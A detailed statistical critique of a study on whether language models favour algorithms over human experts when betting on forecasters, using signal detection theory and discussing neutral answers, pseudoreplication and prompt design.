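In the regressions by Bo and colleagues, when the human was the stronger predictor, the larger model of a pair had 4.6 times the smaller model's odds of betting correctly in 2024 (a log-odds difference of 1.52) and 1.9 times in 2026 (0.66, p = 0.02). When the algorithm was stronger, the ratios were 8.2 and 3.8.

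The 2026 effect is less certain. Its ratio of 1.9 has a p-value of 0.02, which corresponds to a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 3.4. The effect also matters much less in practice, because when the human was stronger, using the larger model of a pair prevented only about three wrong bets per 100 trials in 2026, compared with more than 35 in 2024.

### Why the larger models have two error rates

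In the regression on the strong-human trials of 2024 alone, the estimated rate of wrong bets is 68% for smaller models (log-odds of 0.74) and 26% for larger ones. The log-odds are 1.77 lower for larger models, which multiplies the odds of a wrong bet by 0.17. In the main regression, the larger models' rate is 32%.

Neutral answers probably explain the gap between 26% and 32%. Bo and colleagues write that they excluded these answers from their analyses, but they report 4,800 trials in the strong-human regression, which is every strong-human prompt they sent in 2024. If the neutral answers stayed in, they counted as not backing the algorithm, which would lower the error rate.

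The numbers fit this explanation well:

- Neutral answers made up 9.9% of the 9,600 replies, or about 950. GPT-4 Turbo gave 94% of them, about 893, which means it declined to choose in roughly three quarters of its 1,200 replies.
- Its neutral answers were spread evenly over the two conditions, so about 447 of them fell in the strong-human trials. The larger models gave 2,400 replies in those trials, which leaves about 1,953 actual bets.
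- If 32.3% of those bets were wrong, that makes about 631 wrong bets. As a share of all 2,400 replies, 631 is 26.3%.

The match is probably a little closer than it should be, because the regressions describe a typical task and don't count bets. Still, it suggests that the larger models bet on the weaker algorithm in 26% of their replies, or 32% of the bets they placed. The second figure better measures how well they chose.

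### Two ways to bet wrong

A model could bet wrong because it can't tell which record is better, or because it prefers the algorithm so strongly that the records don't change its bet. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on imperfect evidence, separates these two problems.

*Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026), in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, illustrates the difference between bias and confusion with a memory test. People study 25 faces, then see them again mixed with 25 new ones and label each face old or new. One person gets 84% of the old faces and 84% of the new ones right. Another gets 98% of the old faces right but only 50% of the new ones. By the theory's standard measure, both are equally good at telling old faces from new. The second person's average is lower, 74% against 84%, because they are more inclined to answer "old".

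The same idea works for the bets, with "algorithm" in place of "old". Let L_A be a model's log-odds of betting on the algorithm when the algorithm is stronger, and L_H its log-odds of betting on the algorithm when the human is stronger. Two quantities then describe its behaviour:

- Lean is (L_A + L_H)/2. It is zero for a model with no preference and positive for one that favours the algorithm.
- Discrimination is (L_A − L_H)/2. It is zero if the model bets the same way whichever predictor is stronger, and it grows as the model's bets follow the records more closely.

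For the smaller models of 2024, the log-odds of a correct bet were 1.26 when the algorithm was stronger and −0.78 when the human was stronger. L_A and L_H are the log-odds of betting on the algorithm in those two cases, so L_A is 1.26. When the human is stronger, the correct bet is on the human, so the sign flips and L_H is 0.78. The lean is (1.26 + 0.78)/2 = 1.02, and the discrimination is (1.26 − 0.78)/2 = 0.24.

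For the larger 2024 models, L_A is 3.36 and L_H is −0.74, which gives a lean of 1.31 and a discrimination of 2.05. The table adds the 2026 models and shows how often each group would bet wrong with zero lean and the same discrimination. All of these figures are this report's calculations from the published coefficients.

| Models | Lean | Discrimination | Wrong bets, both conditions | Wrong bets if the lean were zero |
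|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 1.02 | 0.24 | 45% | 44% |
| Larger, 2024 | 1.31 | 2.05 | 18% | 11% |
| Smaller, 2026 | 0.73 | 3.38 | 4.1% | 3.3% |
| Larger, 2026 | 1.07 | 4.38 | 2.0% | 1.2% |

Removing the smaller 2024 models' bias toward algorithms would have barely improved their accuracy. They would have bet on weak algorithms less often but on weak humans more often, and still been wrong 44% of the time. If they had kept the bias but matched the larger models' ability to tell which option was more accurate, they would have been wrong only about 15% of the time.

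Bias accounts for more of the remaining errors in the larger 2024 models. Without that bias, these models would have made about a third fewer wrong bets.

The 2026 leans are very uncertain. The smaller models' lean is half the coefficient for a stronger algorithm, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 1.5. The larger models' lean depends on a few wrong bets. If each model answered as many prompts as the 2024 models did, an error rate of 0.4% means about eight wrong bets in the 1,800 trials where the algorithm was stronger. With four wrong bets instead of eight, the lean would be about 1.4, and with sixteen, about 0.7. The discrimination figures are also imprecise, but they clearly rose a great deal from 2024.

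### Are larger models less biased?

Larger models bet on a worse algorithm less often than smaller models do. Bo and colleagues conclude from the strong-human regression that larger models are "much less algorithm-appreciative", but that regression covers only trials in which the human was better, so it can't show whether larger models have a weaker preference for algorithms. A model could do well in those trials because it has no preference for the algorithm, or because it has one but reads the records well enough to overcome it.

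Wixted warns about the same problem in memory research. If a test contains only old faces, someone who answers "old" every time gets a perfect score even if they remember nothing, so the test needs new faces too. Likewise, measuring a model's bias requires both trials where the human is more accurate and trials where the algorithm is.

With both kinds included, the larger models' lean in 2024 was 1.31, compared with 1.02 for the smaller ones. L_H, which is lean minus discrimination, was 1.52 lower for the larger models. Their discrimination was 1.81 higher, but their greater lean offset 0.29 of that gain. On this scale, better reading of the records accounts for all of the improvement.

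Whether larger models count as less biased depends on what "biased" means, and there are at least three reasonable ways to measure it.

One measure is the share of all bets that go to the algorithm, which would be 50% for a model without a preference. The regression implies about 73% for the smaller 2024 models and 64% for the larger ones. By this measure Bo and colleagues are right, and it is the measure that matters most to someone choosing a model.

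Another measure of bias is how often a model would pick the algorithm if the records gave it no reason to prefer either predictor. If that situation lies halfway between the two conditions on the log-odds scale, the lean implies that smaller models would pick the algorithm about 73% of the time and larger ones about 79%. By this measure, the larger models are no less biased. Bo and colleagues did not test equal records, so these percentages are predictions.

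The third measure is how much better the human has to be before the model bets on them. In the standard design, the stronger predictor gets about four more cases right than the weaker one. If each extra correct prediction shifts the log-odds by the same amount, the larger 2024 models would need the human to be ahead by 4 × 1.31/2.05, or about 2.6 predictions, to bet on the human more often than not. The smaller ones would need a lead of 17, which is impossible with ten cases. In 2026, a lead of about one would be enough for either group. Larger models look much less biased by this measure, but mostly because each piece of evidence affects them more.

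These leads are only rough. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) found in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* that models doing a different task responded to the direction of the evidence but hardly to its strength. If the same is true of the bets, a model might bet on a human who is ahead by one almost as often as on a human who is ahead by four.

The difference between 1.02 and 1.31 also deserves little weight. Log-odds can be more spread out in one model than in another, so the same shift can mean different things. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how models judge whether an AI wrote a text, found that the same models' log-odds varied far more from text to text after the final stages of training than before them. If we calculate the 2024 leans with the normal distribution, as is usual in signal detection theory, they are 0.63 for smaller models and 0.69 for larger ones. We can safely conclude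 that the larger models' lean was no smaller, but not that it was greater.

### Does size usually work this way?

Research on other tasks has found a similar pattern. Dong and colleagues tested 44 open-weight models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each question described a situation and a tool, such as a humidifier in a very dry room, and asked whether using the tool was wise. They measured each model's sensitivity, which corresponds to discrimination, and its criterion, which is the amount of evidence it needs before it answers yes.

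Sensitivity generally rose with size within a family. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, it rose from 0.34 at 4 billion parameters to 0.58 at 32 billion. Size did not determine the criterion. Of two versions of Mistral Small with 24 billion parameters, one was biased against answering yes and the other toward it.

Within some families, the criterion moved closer to neutral as the models grew. Dong and colleagues attribute part of this to rising sensitivity, because their criterion behaves like a bias divided by sensitivity. The third measure above behaves the same way, so the lead a human needs gets smaller when discrimination rises, even if the lean stays the same.

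*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) uses nearly the same arithmetic on personality questionnaires, which contain pairs of opposite statements such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". A model that tends to agree with everything will agree with both, so the average of the two kinds of answer measures that tendency, and half the difference between them measures the trait. Among 46 open models, the tendency was only slightly weaker in larger ones (correlations between −0.14 and −0.25, none statistically significant). It was weaker in the ten commercial models but didn't disappear. This is indirect evidence about the bets, because a habit of agreeing is not the same as a preference for algorithms.

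By contrast, *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) found that larger models generally resist cognitive biases better, with smaller gains beyond 32 billion parameters. Larger models may have weaker biases, or they may be better at working out the right answer despite them. An average resistance score doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### What individual models did

Llama 3.1 8B is the clearest case of confusion. It chose at random, with discrimination near zero and a lean just below zero. Llama 3 8B and Claude 3 Haiku had an extreme lean on the tasks where they almost always chose the algorithm.

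The bets don't fully support calling these two models biased and Llama 3.1 8B confused. A model that always picks the algorithm has a discrimination of zero whether it misread the records or read them correctly and ignored them. The smaller models' average discrimination of 0.24 may therefore understate how much they could learn from the records, because a strong enough lean toward one option hides any ability to read them.

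The pairs also disagree about whether the larger model leans less. Because each condition made up half of the trials, a model that places more than half of its bets on the algorithm must have a positive lean. The four pairs of 2024 compare as follows:

| Pair | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | Favoured the algorithm on all six tasks | No consistent preference |
| Llama 3 | Favoured the algorithm on all six tasks | Favoured the algorithm on all six tasks |
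| Llama 3.1 | Leaned slightly towards the human | Leaned towards the algorithm |
| Claude 3 | Favoured the algorithm on all six tasks | Favoured the algorithm on all six tasks |

The larger model leaned less in the GPT pair and more in the Llama 3.1 pair. GPT-4 Turbo gave so many neutral answers that it placed only about 8% of the larger models' bets, so it has little influence on their average. If it had bet as often as the others, the larger models' lean would probably have been somewhat lower and their discrimination higher.

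### What "size" stands for

OpenAI and Anthropic have not published parameter counts for their models, so in those pairs "larger" means the more capable and more expensive model.

In the Llama 3 and 3.1 pairs, where the counts are known, the two versions also share the same basic design, but the larger one has 80 processing layers instead of 32, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

The 2024 GPT pair, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, is the least controlled comparison of size because the models belong to different generations and so differ in training as well as (presumably) in size. Either difference could explain any advantage of GPT-4 Turbo.

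The Llama 4 pair of 2026 is also complicated because the two models differ in total size but use the same number of parameters at a time. Both are divided into many parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each piece of text. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) gives totals of 109 billion parameters for Scout and 400 billion for Maverick, so Maverick can store more than Scout without doing much more computation per word. Meta also trained the smaller model on more data, with about 40 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for Scout and about 22 trillion for Maverick, according to the specifications in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*.

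## How far can these error rates be trusted?

### A model that mostly refused to bet

GPT-4 Turbo's good score in 2024 is based on the roughly one quarter of its replies in which it placed a bet. Bo and colleagues excluded the rest, about 890 neutral answers, from their main analysis.

That leaves GPT-4 Turbo with about 307 bets across six tasks and two conditions, an average of 26 for each combination, while the other models have close to 100. On heart disease it may have placed only about ten. Neutral answers made up 12.6% of all models' replies on that task, or about 202. If GPT-4 Turbo gave 94% of them, as it did overall, it answered about 190 of its 200 heart-disease prompts neutrally.

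Leaving out neutral answers is defensible, because the study measures which predictor a model favours and a refusal to bet doesn't show that. The refusals were also spread evenly across the two conditions, so leaving them out doesn't by itself bias the comparison between humans and algorithms. But the published figures don't show whether GPT-4 Turbo bet mainly when the records were clear-cut. If it did, its score makes it look better at choosing than it is.

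Refusals could be counted as failures because, under the terms of the prompt, refusing loses the $100 for certain. Chu and Huang used a stricter rule in their own tests, scoring any reply they couldn't parse as a wrong decision. By that rule, GPT-4 Turbo would fail at least 74% of its trials, even if every bet it placed was correct.

The table shows how the stricter rule affects the 2024 comparison between smaller and larger models. Its figures are also this report's own calculations, which combine the earlier error rates with the published share of neutral answers.

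| Models, 2024 | Failures, human stronger | Failures, algorithm stronger | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 69% | 22% | 45% |
| Larger, neutral answers left out | 32% | 3% | 18% |
| Larger, neutral answers counted as failures | 45% | 21% | 33% |

The smaller models gave few neutral answers, so their error rates barely change under either rule. The larger models' advantage shrinks from 27 percentage points to 12, and one model accounts for nearly all of that drop.

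The separate regression on strong-human trials seems to have kept the neutral answers among its 4,800 trials. This makes the larger models look slightly better than they are. Their odds of a wrong bet are 0.17 times the smaller models' odds in that regression, compared with 0.22 times in the main regression.

Bo and colleagues don't say in the text how many answers were neutral in the 2026 round. If any of the newer models often refused to bet, its low error rate covers only the bets it placed.

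### An algorithm against a cardiologist

The printed prompt begins "We've built an algorithm", which presents the user as one of the algorithm's builders. Language models tend to agree with their users, so some of the apparent preference for algorithms could be deference to the user.

The other asymmetry should favour the human, who has a profession, such as cardiologist or probation officer, while the algorithm is just "an algorithm". In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), models revised their answers much more when told an opinion came from human experts than when told the same opinion came from friends or other language models. When a human and another model disagreed and the tested model changed its answer, it usually moved towards the human if the prompt called the human an expert, but towards the other model if the prompt called the human a friend.

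The bets therefore compare an unnamed algorithm with a credentialed human, and the result might not carry over to a human without credentials. When Bo and colleagues asked models to rate their trust, the matching title "expert algorithm" raised the ratings, but they didn't try it in the bets.

The paper also randomised which predictor came first, but it doesn't specify which parts of the prompt this affected. The printed prompt names the pair in five places. The algorithm comes first in the opening sentence and the rows of predictions, and the cardiologist comes first in the other three.

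*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) shows how far the format of a question can move a result. It asked ten models whether an AI agent should carry out a proposed action, such as deleting a file, or do something else, such as check with the user first. Each model judged the same 48 cases in five formats that should have been equivalent. The share of "act" answers moved by up to 4.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.8, the steadiest model, and by up to 52.5 points for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. The shift for GPT-OSS-20B is larger than the 46-point gap between the two conditions that the smaller models of 2024 showed in the bets, all of which used a single format.

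### What happened with two algorithms

To check whether something in the prompt other than the human and the algorithm was producing the preference, Bo and colleagues reran two of the six tasks with an algorithm in both roles, keeping the accuracies and the number of prompts per task the same. The predictors were called "Algorithm A" and "Algorithm B" in the recidivism task, and had random names, "Algorithm g31XK" and "Algorithm ELeyT", in the student performance task.

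With no human involved, the preference disappeared. The models chose Algorithm A 50% of the time. Excluding GPT-3.5 Turbo, they chose ELeyT 52% of the time, which is within the range of chance for 1,400 bets. The two tasks tested were those with the strongest preference in the main experiment. So the layout of the rows, the answer format and the wording of the bet can't explain the preference on their own.

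The exception is GPT-3.5 Turbo, which favoured ELeyT. Bo and colleagues attribute this to chance because no other model showed a significant preference. They may be right. Eight models and two tasks make 16 comparisons, and even if no model had any preference, there would be a 56% chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level. But chance is a plausible explanation only if the preference was mild, and they don't give its size in the text. If it wasn't chance, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured a meaningless string of letters, and some of its preference for the word "algorithm" might be equally meaningless.

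An even split between the two algorithms also doesn't show that the models bet well. A model would choose A half the time whether it always backed the stronger algorithm or bet at random. A more useful measure is how often each model picked the stronger algorithm. If Llama 3 8B reliably picked the stronger one, it could interpret the records, and its bets against the probation officer would look like bias rather than confusion. Bo and colleagues chart these rates without giving percentages, and say only that performance didn't depend on which algorithm was stronger.

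There was no run with two humans. If models picked the better of two cardiologists less often than the better of two algorithms, that would show they read human records less well, which could cause wrong bets even if they had no preference between humans and algorithms. The two-algorithm run also doesn't test the effect of the prompt's opening phrase, because if both algorithms came from the person asking, deference to that person would favour neither.

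### Thousands of answers from eight models

The regressions let the baseline, the effect of model size and the effect of which predictor is stronger vary across the six tasks, but they don't allow for differences between individual models. A quirk of Llama 3 8B could affect all 1,200 of its replies, and the regressions would still count them as 1,200 independent pieces of evidence about small models.

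Treating repeated answers from one model as if they came from separate models is called pseudoreplication. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2025) compares it to treating forty answers from one person as answers from forty people. Lin argues that the sample size in a comparison between models is the number of models, and that researchers with fewer than five independent models should describe what those models did and not generalise to others. Bo and colleagues had four smaller and four larger models in 2024, and three of each in 2026.

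A simple test shows how little four pairs can prove. Suppose the larger model did better in every pair. If size made no difference, each pair would be a coin toss, and the chance that all four tosses fell the same way, in either direction, would be 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. With the three pairs of 2026 it would be 25%. A test that only counts which model of each pair did better could therefore never reach the usual 5% threshold, however many prompts each model answered. (A test that also used the size of the differences could, but only if they were very consistent.)

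The more alike one model's answers are, the more information is lost. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, takes the standard formula from survey research, which divides the number of answers by 1 + ρ(n − 1). Here n is the number of answers per model, and ρ runs from 0, if answers from the same model are no more alike than answers from different models, to 1, if each model's answers are all identical. With 1,200 answers per model, even a modest ρ of 0.1 makes the divisor about 121, so the 9,600 bets would be worth about 79 independent ones for comparing model sizes.

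The true ρ for the bets is unknown, but the models clearly differed a lot. The p-value of 0.02 for the size effect in 2026 is therefore too low, and the odds ratio range of 1.1 to 3.4 calculated from it earlier is too narrow. According to *GYROval*, even panels of 11 to 20 models give false alarms in 8% to 12% of tests, when the rate should be 5%.

The larger models tested still bet correctly more often as a group, and the 44-model study by Dong and colleagues, described earlier, found a similar pattern on another task. But there is only weak statistical support for generalizing from these pairs to larger models as a whole.

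This problem is less of a threat to the finding that models prefer the algorithm. Every model was tested in both conditions, so each can be compared with itself, and a model that is generally bad at counting will be bad at it in both. Five of the eight 2024 models favoured the algorithm on all six tasks, so the preference is unlikely to be a quirk of one model, though these results don't establish whether another model would share it.

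### Did each prompt show a new record?

Bo and colleagues don't say whether they drew a new set of ten cases for each of the 100 prompts per task and condition.

If the researchers wrote new records for every prompt, each prompt is a fresh test, and lucky or unlucky records largely average out. If they wrote one set for each task and condition and reused it, all 9,600 bets of 2024 were based on only 12 sets of records. The 100 replies to each set would then be nearly identical, because the models ran at a low temperature. In *DelegationBench*, where several models ran at a higher temperature of 1, Pochampally asked every question five times. Depending on the model, all five answers were identical for between 53% and 94% of the scenarios.

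*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of model testing, explains that in the extreme case, when the answers in a group agree perfectly, the group counts as a single observation.

Reused records would also make the differences between tasks harder to interpret. The models chose the algorithm in 70% of student-performance trials and 53% of heart-disease trials. If each task and condition had only one set of records, this gap could equally come from the subject matter or from the particular records used. For instance, the printed heart-disease prompt has nine correct predictions against six, and another task might have had nine against four. The regression can't separate the two explanations, because it would attribute the effect of an unusual record to the task.

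Chu and Huang ran each model once through each of 324 scenarios and based their margins of error on how much results varied between groups of related scenarios. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the best decision 80.9% of the time, with a margin from 77.6% to 84.3%. Because they tested many scenarios instead of repeating a few, the margin reflects how the model might do on a new scenario, which is usually what people want to know.

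The researchers' prompt files would settle the question about the records. Rerunning the whole 2024 experiment with new records may no longer be possible, because Claude 3 Sonnet has been deprecated. Bo and colleagues had to replace it in a later check on stated trust.

### One gap, and what a range of gaps would show

Every trial used the same gap in accuracy, so the experiment tested each model only with the human far ahead or the algorithm far ahead. It is unknown how a model bets when their records are close or tied.

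A better design would vary the accuracy gap between the human and the algorithm from 0 to 40 percentage points in both directions. One of them could always get nine out of ten predictions right while the other got nine, eight, seven, six or five right. Counting each direction separately, that makes nine gaps. At 22 prompts per gap, each model would answer 198 prompts per task, close to the 200 it answered in 2024.

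Plotting the share of bets on the algorithm against its lead would give a curve for each model. In the simplest case the curve follows

log-odds of betting on the algorithm = a + b × g,

where g is the number of correct predictions by which the algorithm is ahead (negative if it is behind). The value of a is the lean, and it can be read straight off the bets on tied records. The value of b is the effect of one extra correct prediction, so 4b is the discrimination in the existing experiment. The curve crosses 50% where g = −a/b, which shows how far ahead the human has to be before the model backs the human more often than not.

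The table shows such curves, derived from the lean and discrimination figures in the previous section. Only the two outer columns are based on data. The middle three are this report's predictions, which assume that the formula holds.

| Models | Human ahead by 4 | Human ahead by 2 | Tied | Algorithm ahead by 2 | Algorithm ahead by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 69% | 71% | 73% | 76% | 78% |
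| Larger, 2024 | 32% | 57% | 79% | 91% | 97% |
| Smaller, 2026 | 7% | 28% | 67% | 92% | 98% |
| Larger, 2026 | 3.5% | 25% | 74% | 96% | 99.6% |

*Share of bets on the algorithm*

The newer models appear to make almost no errors when one predictor is four ahead. If the formula is right, they would still bet on the weaker algorithm about a quarter of the time when the human is two ahead. That rate would stay near 5% if they respond only to which predictor is ahead and not to the size of the lead, as the models Dong and colleagues tested mostly did. The January 2026 results fit both possibilities equally well. Close contests are probably more common in practice than a choice between an excellent predictor and a useless one.

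The formula for lean and discrimination is also open to doubt because it assumes that the strength of the evidence varies equally for the two kinds of case being told apart. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested how well three models told correct statements from incorrect ones over 168,000 trials, and found unequal variation in all three. Raising the temperature changed both the models' sensitivity and their bias. Lean and discrimination at a temperature of 0.3 may therefore not hold at another temperature, and the behaviour on tied records may not lie halfway between the two conditions. Nine measured points could reveal such an error, but the existing data have only two, which a straight line always fits perfectly.

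A flat curve could reflect either confusion or a very strong preference. Testing more extreme records would help distinguish the two, such as a human with ten correct predictions and an algorithm with none. So would testing the same accuracy gaps between two algorithms, where a preference for algorithms can't affect the choice.

Record length should vary too, because a small lead over ten cases is weak evidence. If one predictor gets eight right and the other six, a reader with no prior opinion should still give the second an 18% chance of being better, so betting on it would be a poor choice but not an absurd one. With 80 and 60 correct out of 100, that chance falls below 1%. But a hundred rows are much harder to count, especially for a model that has to answer immediately.

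That last restriction probably raised the error rates. In a related experiment, *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models tools whose results the researchers had altered. When a calculation program returned a moderately wrong number, the smaller of two Qwen3 models passed it on 52% of the time, and its reasoning version 39%. The larger model's rates were 38% without reasoning and 19% with it. If reasoning helps as much with track records, the 2024 bets overstate how often the same models would go wrong when allowed to reason first.

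### From placing a bet to doing a job

The $100 in the prompt is imaginary, and the reply has no consequences. An agent, meaning a model that uses software tools to carry out a task, would face a less clearly defined version of this choice. It might have to find the predictors' past results, notice that they matter and then hand the work to one of them, without being asked which is better.

*DelegationBench* tests whether models' answers to a question match their actions in a similar situation. After the models judged the proposed actions, Pochampally gave them 48 of the same scenarios as tasks, with 15 simulated tools and the option to ask the user a question. All ten models stopped to ask less often when they had to do the work than when they judged someone else's proposal. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash's from 40% to 6.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol's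 rate fell least, from 19.2% to 15.8%.

Each model took the proposed action more often in the scenarios where it more often said "act". But the models that said "act" most often overall were not the ones that acted most often. If anything, the order was reversed, although this depended heavily on the two Gemini models. By analogy, the bets might show which tasks are likely to lead a given model to trust the wrong source, but be a poor guide to which model to deploy.

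The analogy is limited because *DelegationBench* is about permission, on which even the human annotators often disagreed, whereas the bets have a correct answer. When Pochampally gave three of the models an explicit written rule, they followed it at least 97% of the time, averaged over cases that called for acting and cases that called for asking. A clear track record may work more like a rule than a judgement call. Pochampally also can't say which of three changes caused the drop in the tasks, where the model no longer saw the proposed action, had to construct its own, and read nothing about permission.

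Results from Chu and Huang suggest that a model can read a record correctly and still act badly on it. They wrote 36 pairs of scenarios that differed only in the evidence about a partner, such as whether its last job had succeeded. Claude Sonnet 5 switched or kept its choice as the evidence required in all 36 pairs, so a test that checked only this would have given it a perfect score. But it made the best choice in both scenarios in a pair only 86% of the time. In one pair, the cheapest policy was to keep the basic contract after a success and move to a performance contract after a failure. Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after the success and an even more protective one after the failure.

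Agents also accept bad results from software when they could have done better alone. In the study by Yang and colleagues, models that had answered a question correctly without help gave the wrong answer 56% of the time on average after an altered web search, and 34% of the time after an altered calculation. In some cases, a model's written reasoning questioned the result, or even contained the right answer, but the model still gave the wrong one. Larger models generally repeated fewer wrong results, but not with every tool. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B repeated 58% of the wrong calculations, slightly more than the 55% for the smaller GPT-OSS-20B.

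These agents weren't choosing between a human and an algorithm, so their error rates can't be compared with the rates of wrong bets. In the comparison that comes closest to that choice, Yang and colleagues showed models the same wrong calculations either as a tool's output or as information from the user. The models adopted the calculations far more often when they came from the tool. With web searches and with summaries written by another AI, it made little difference whether the tool or the user supplied the text.

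## Do other ways of asking show the same preference for algorithms?

Language models have favoured the human, the algorithm or neither, depending on how researchers put the question. Much of the variation comes from whether the prompt presents the human as an expert. That can't explain the bets, because the 2024 models leaned towards the algorithm even though the human was an expert.

### Asking models whom they trust

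Bo and colleagues also asked the same eight models directly how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, on a scale from 1 to 100. The prompt showed no track record, so these ratings measure stated trust. The tasks ranged from piloting a plane to composing a song, and 26 came from the 2019 study by Castelo, Bos and Lehmann. Each model rated the human and the algorithm in the same reply, and gave 100 ratings of each per task.

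In mid-2024, all eight models gave the human higher trust ratings than the algorithm on average. The gap ranged from 5.14 points for Claude 3 Sonnet to 30.68 for Llama 3 70B. Five models rated the human significantly higher on every task, whereas people in the 2019 study preferred the human on 77% of tasks.

Smaller models stated a stronger preference for humans, with an average gap of 21.16 points compared with 15.68 for larger models. Yet as a group, smaller models also bet on a worse algorithm more often. The pattern didn't hold in every pair, because Llama 3 70B had the widest gap of all eight models and so must have favoured humans more than its smaller counterpart did. Larger models also followed people's opinions more closely from task to task, even though their average gap was narrower.

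The models' trust ratings depended on the algorithm's name. Ratings were lower for an "LLM agent" (LLM is short for large language model) than for a plain "algorithm", and higher when the algorithm had a title matching the human's, such as "autonomous driving algorithm" opposite a driver. Under both of these names, every model still rated the human significantly higher.

The purpose of a decision can also affect how much a model trusts algorithms. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language model outputs exhibit algorithm aversion?*, had GPT-3.5 rate algorithmic tools for six kinds of decision. Its ratings showed less trust when the decision was meant to serve human-centred goals, and more when the goals were machine-centred, than when the prompt gave no particular aim. Human participants showed a similar pattern.

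By January 2026 the stated preference for humans had largely disappeared. The average gap between ratings of the human and the algorithm was close to zero for the six newer models. Only GPT-5 had a significant gap, in favour of the algorithm (p = 0.04), and with six models there is about a 26% chance of at least one such result even if none has a preference. However, all six models rated the algorithm higher significantly more than half the time.

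These two findings are compatible. Suppose a model rates the algorithm 5 points higher on 18 tasks and the human 10 points higher on the other nine. The average gap is zero, but the algorithm is rated higher in two thirds of the comparisons. The newer models still tended to prefer humans for subjective tasks, which is consistent with this explanation.

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that when users asked for the best options in several domains, models repeatedly ranked AI first. This is a related preference, but it is for AI as a subject or product rather than for an algorithm's forecast over a person's.

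### Why the gap between ratings and bets reversed

To compare ratings with bets on the six tasks that both experiments shared, Bo and colleagues counted a higher rating for the human as a choice of the human. In 2024, all eight models chose the human more often in ratings than in bets, by a median factor of 2.62. In 2026, all six models chose the human less often in ratings than in bets, although the evidence was weaker for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 4 Scout.

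Both halves of the ratio had changed. The betting regressions imply the following shares, which are this report's own calculation.

| Models | Bets on the human, 2024 | Bets on the human, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 27% | 47% |
| Larger | 36% | 48% |

The newer models bet on the human in close to 50% of trials, as expected of a model that always bets on the stronger predictor. Their ratio fell below 1, which means they rated the human higher less than about 48% of the time. The older models bet on the human in about a third of trials but usually rated the human higher.

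However, the ratio is a poor measure of inconsistency. A model that always rated the human higher and never made a wrong bet would have a ratio of 2 without being inconsistent. Someone can trust cardiologists more than software in general and still bet on a program that has just outperformed a particular cardiologist.

In the strong-human condition of 2024, the track record and most models' stated trust both favoured the human, but the smaller models still bet on the algorithm about two-thirds of the time.

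Two of the 2024 models leaned the same way in both experiments. Claude 3 Sonnet chose the human less than half the time whether it was rating or betting, and Llama 3.1 8B chose the human more than half the time in both.

### The earlier experiment that found aversion

In 2024, Bo and colleagues used an earlier version of the one-prompt bet and concluded that GPT-3.5 Turbo was averse to algorithms. In the later bets, however, the same model favoured the algorithm on all six tasks.

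The earlier experiment was a conversation. In the student-performance task, GPT-3.5 first read that the researchers had built a statistical model to predict students' grades. It then read about one student at a time, including how many courses the student had failed and how many hours they studied each week. It guessed the student's percentile rank, then saw the statistical model's guess and the true rank. After up to 15 students, it had to choose between predicting one last student's rank itself and using the statistical model's prediction. It would win $1 if the chosen prediction was within five percentiles of the true rank.

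As in the 2015 study of people, there were four groups, which differed in whose forecasts GPT-3.5 had seen before choosing. Each group had 50 conversations.

| What GPT-3.5 had seen | Chose the statistical model |
|---|---|
| Neither forecaster | Almost always |
| Its own forecasts | 98% |
| The statistical model's forecasts | 12% |
| Both | 66% |

The 98% and 66% are calculated from the paper's table of results. The paper's text gives 34% for the group that saw both, but that can't be right, because the table's average for the two groups that saw the statistical model is 39%. If one group was at 12%, the other must have been at 66%. The 34% is probably the share who chose to make the forecast themselves.

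So GPT-3.5, like people, favored the algorithm less after seeing it make mistakes. But if it had also seen its own forecasts, it mostly went back to favoring the algorithm, which people in the 2015 study didn't do.

Bo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 combinations of five tasks and four alternatives to the statistical model. By their criteria, 12 combinations showed aversion, four leaned that way inconclusively, and four didn't show it. "Aversion" here means that seeing the algorithm's forecasts made GPT-3.5 less likely to choose it. After seeing them, GPT-3.5 still chose the algorithm more often than not in 15 of the 20 combinations.

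The averages below combine the five tasks and cover only the groups that had seen the algorithm's forecasts.

| Alternative to the algorithm | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's own forecasts | 65% |
| Forecasts from "other participants" | 93% |
| A college student | 78% |
| An expert | 47% |

(The "other participants" were GPT-3.5 too. Their forecasts were the median of its own earlier ones.)

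Only the expert could compete with the algorithm. In a regression on the student and expert conversations, replacing the student with an expert lowered the log-odds of choosing the algorithm by 2.13, cutting the odds to about an eighth. The effect was about as strong when GPT-3.5 had not seen the algorithm's forecasts, so it probably came from the job title rather than a comparison of results.

Between this experiment and the later bets, almost everything about the format changed.

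| | 2024 forerunner | Later bets |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Conversation with up to 15 forecasts | One prompt with ten past cases |
| The model's part | Made its own forecasts in some conversations | Only read other forecasts |
| Forecasters shown | Neither, one or both | Always both |
| The human | Itself, other participants, a student or an expert | Always an expert |
| Name of the algorithm | "Statistical model" | "Algorithm" |
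| Type of forecast | Percentiles, ranks or ratings in some tasks | Always yes or no |
| Accuracy | Whatever the real forecasts achieved | 90% or 50% |
| Stake | $1 for a close enough forecast | $100 to bet |

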